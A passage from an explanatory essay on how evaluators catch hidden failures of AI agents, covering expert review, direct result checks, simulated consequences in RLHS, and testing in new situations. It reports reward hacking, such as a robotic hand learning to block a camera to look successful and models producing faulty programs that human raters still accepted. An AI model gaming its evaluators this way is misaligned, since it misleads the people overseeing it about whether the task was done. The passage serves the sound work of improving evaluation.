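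Experts know better where to look for problems. The expert who rechecked the AgentRewardBench runs noticed failures that the first annotators had missed, and OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that users' ratings didn't reveal. But experts may want different things than ordinary users do, and they don't always agree. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* found lower agreement with human labels on how well an agent had worked than on whether it had succeeded, and attributes this to the process being more subjective to judge.

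The most reliable way to catch hidden failures is to check the result directly, by looking up the order's status, weighing what the gripper holds or running the official tests. Such a check doesn't depend on appearances, but it covers only what somebody thought to measure, and it can test the wrong intent. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a language model plays a user who gives instructions to a computer agent. In some runs this user asked the agent not to send something after all, and the agent correctly stopped, but the check marked this as a failure. The simulated users judged the task done in 62% of these cases. That fell to 7% after they learned that the website hadn't changed and judged against the original instruction to submit.

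When the result isn't known yet, raters can see a prediction of it. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators give feedback on an AI adviser after seeing simulated consequences of its advice. Training on this feedback made the advice significantly more useful than training on immediate feedback did, both in simulations and in experiments with people, while satisfaction stayed high. The predictions can be wrong, though, and the researchers say a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

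Testing in new situations catches tricks that depend on the training conditions. For example, a hand that has learned to block one camera will fail visibly if the evaluators move the camera. But new situations won't expose a trick that works on people in general. Wen and colleagues' raters judged new questions and wrote tests that weren't used in training, yet they still accepted faulty programs. Evaluators therefore need to vary the evidence as well as the scene, such as by showing some raters the usual video and others the same video with the measured result. If the two groups' preferences differ, the raters who saw only the usual video were responding to something other than whether the task was done.
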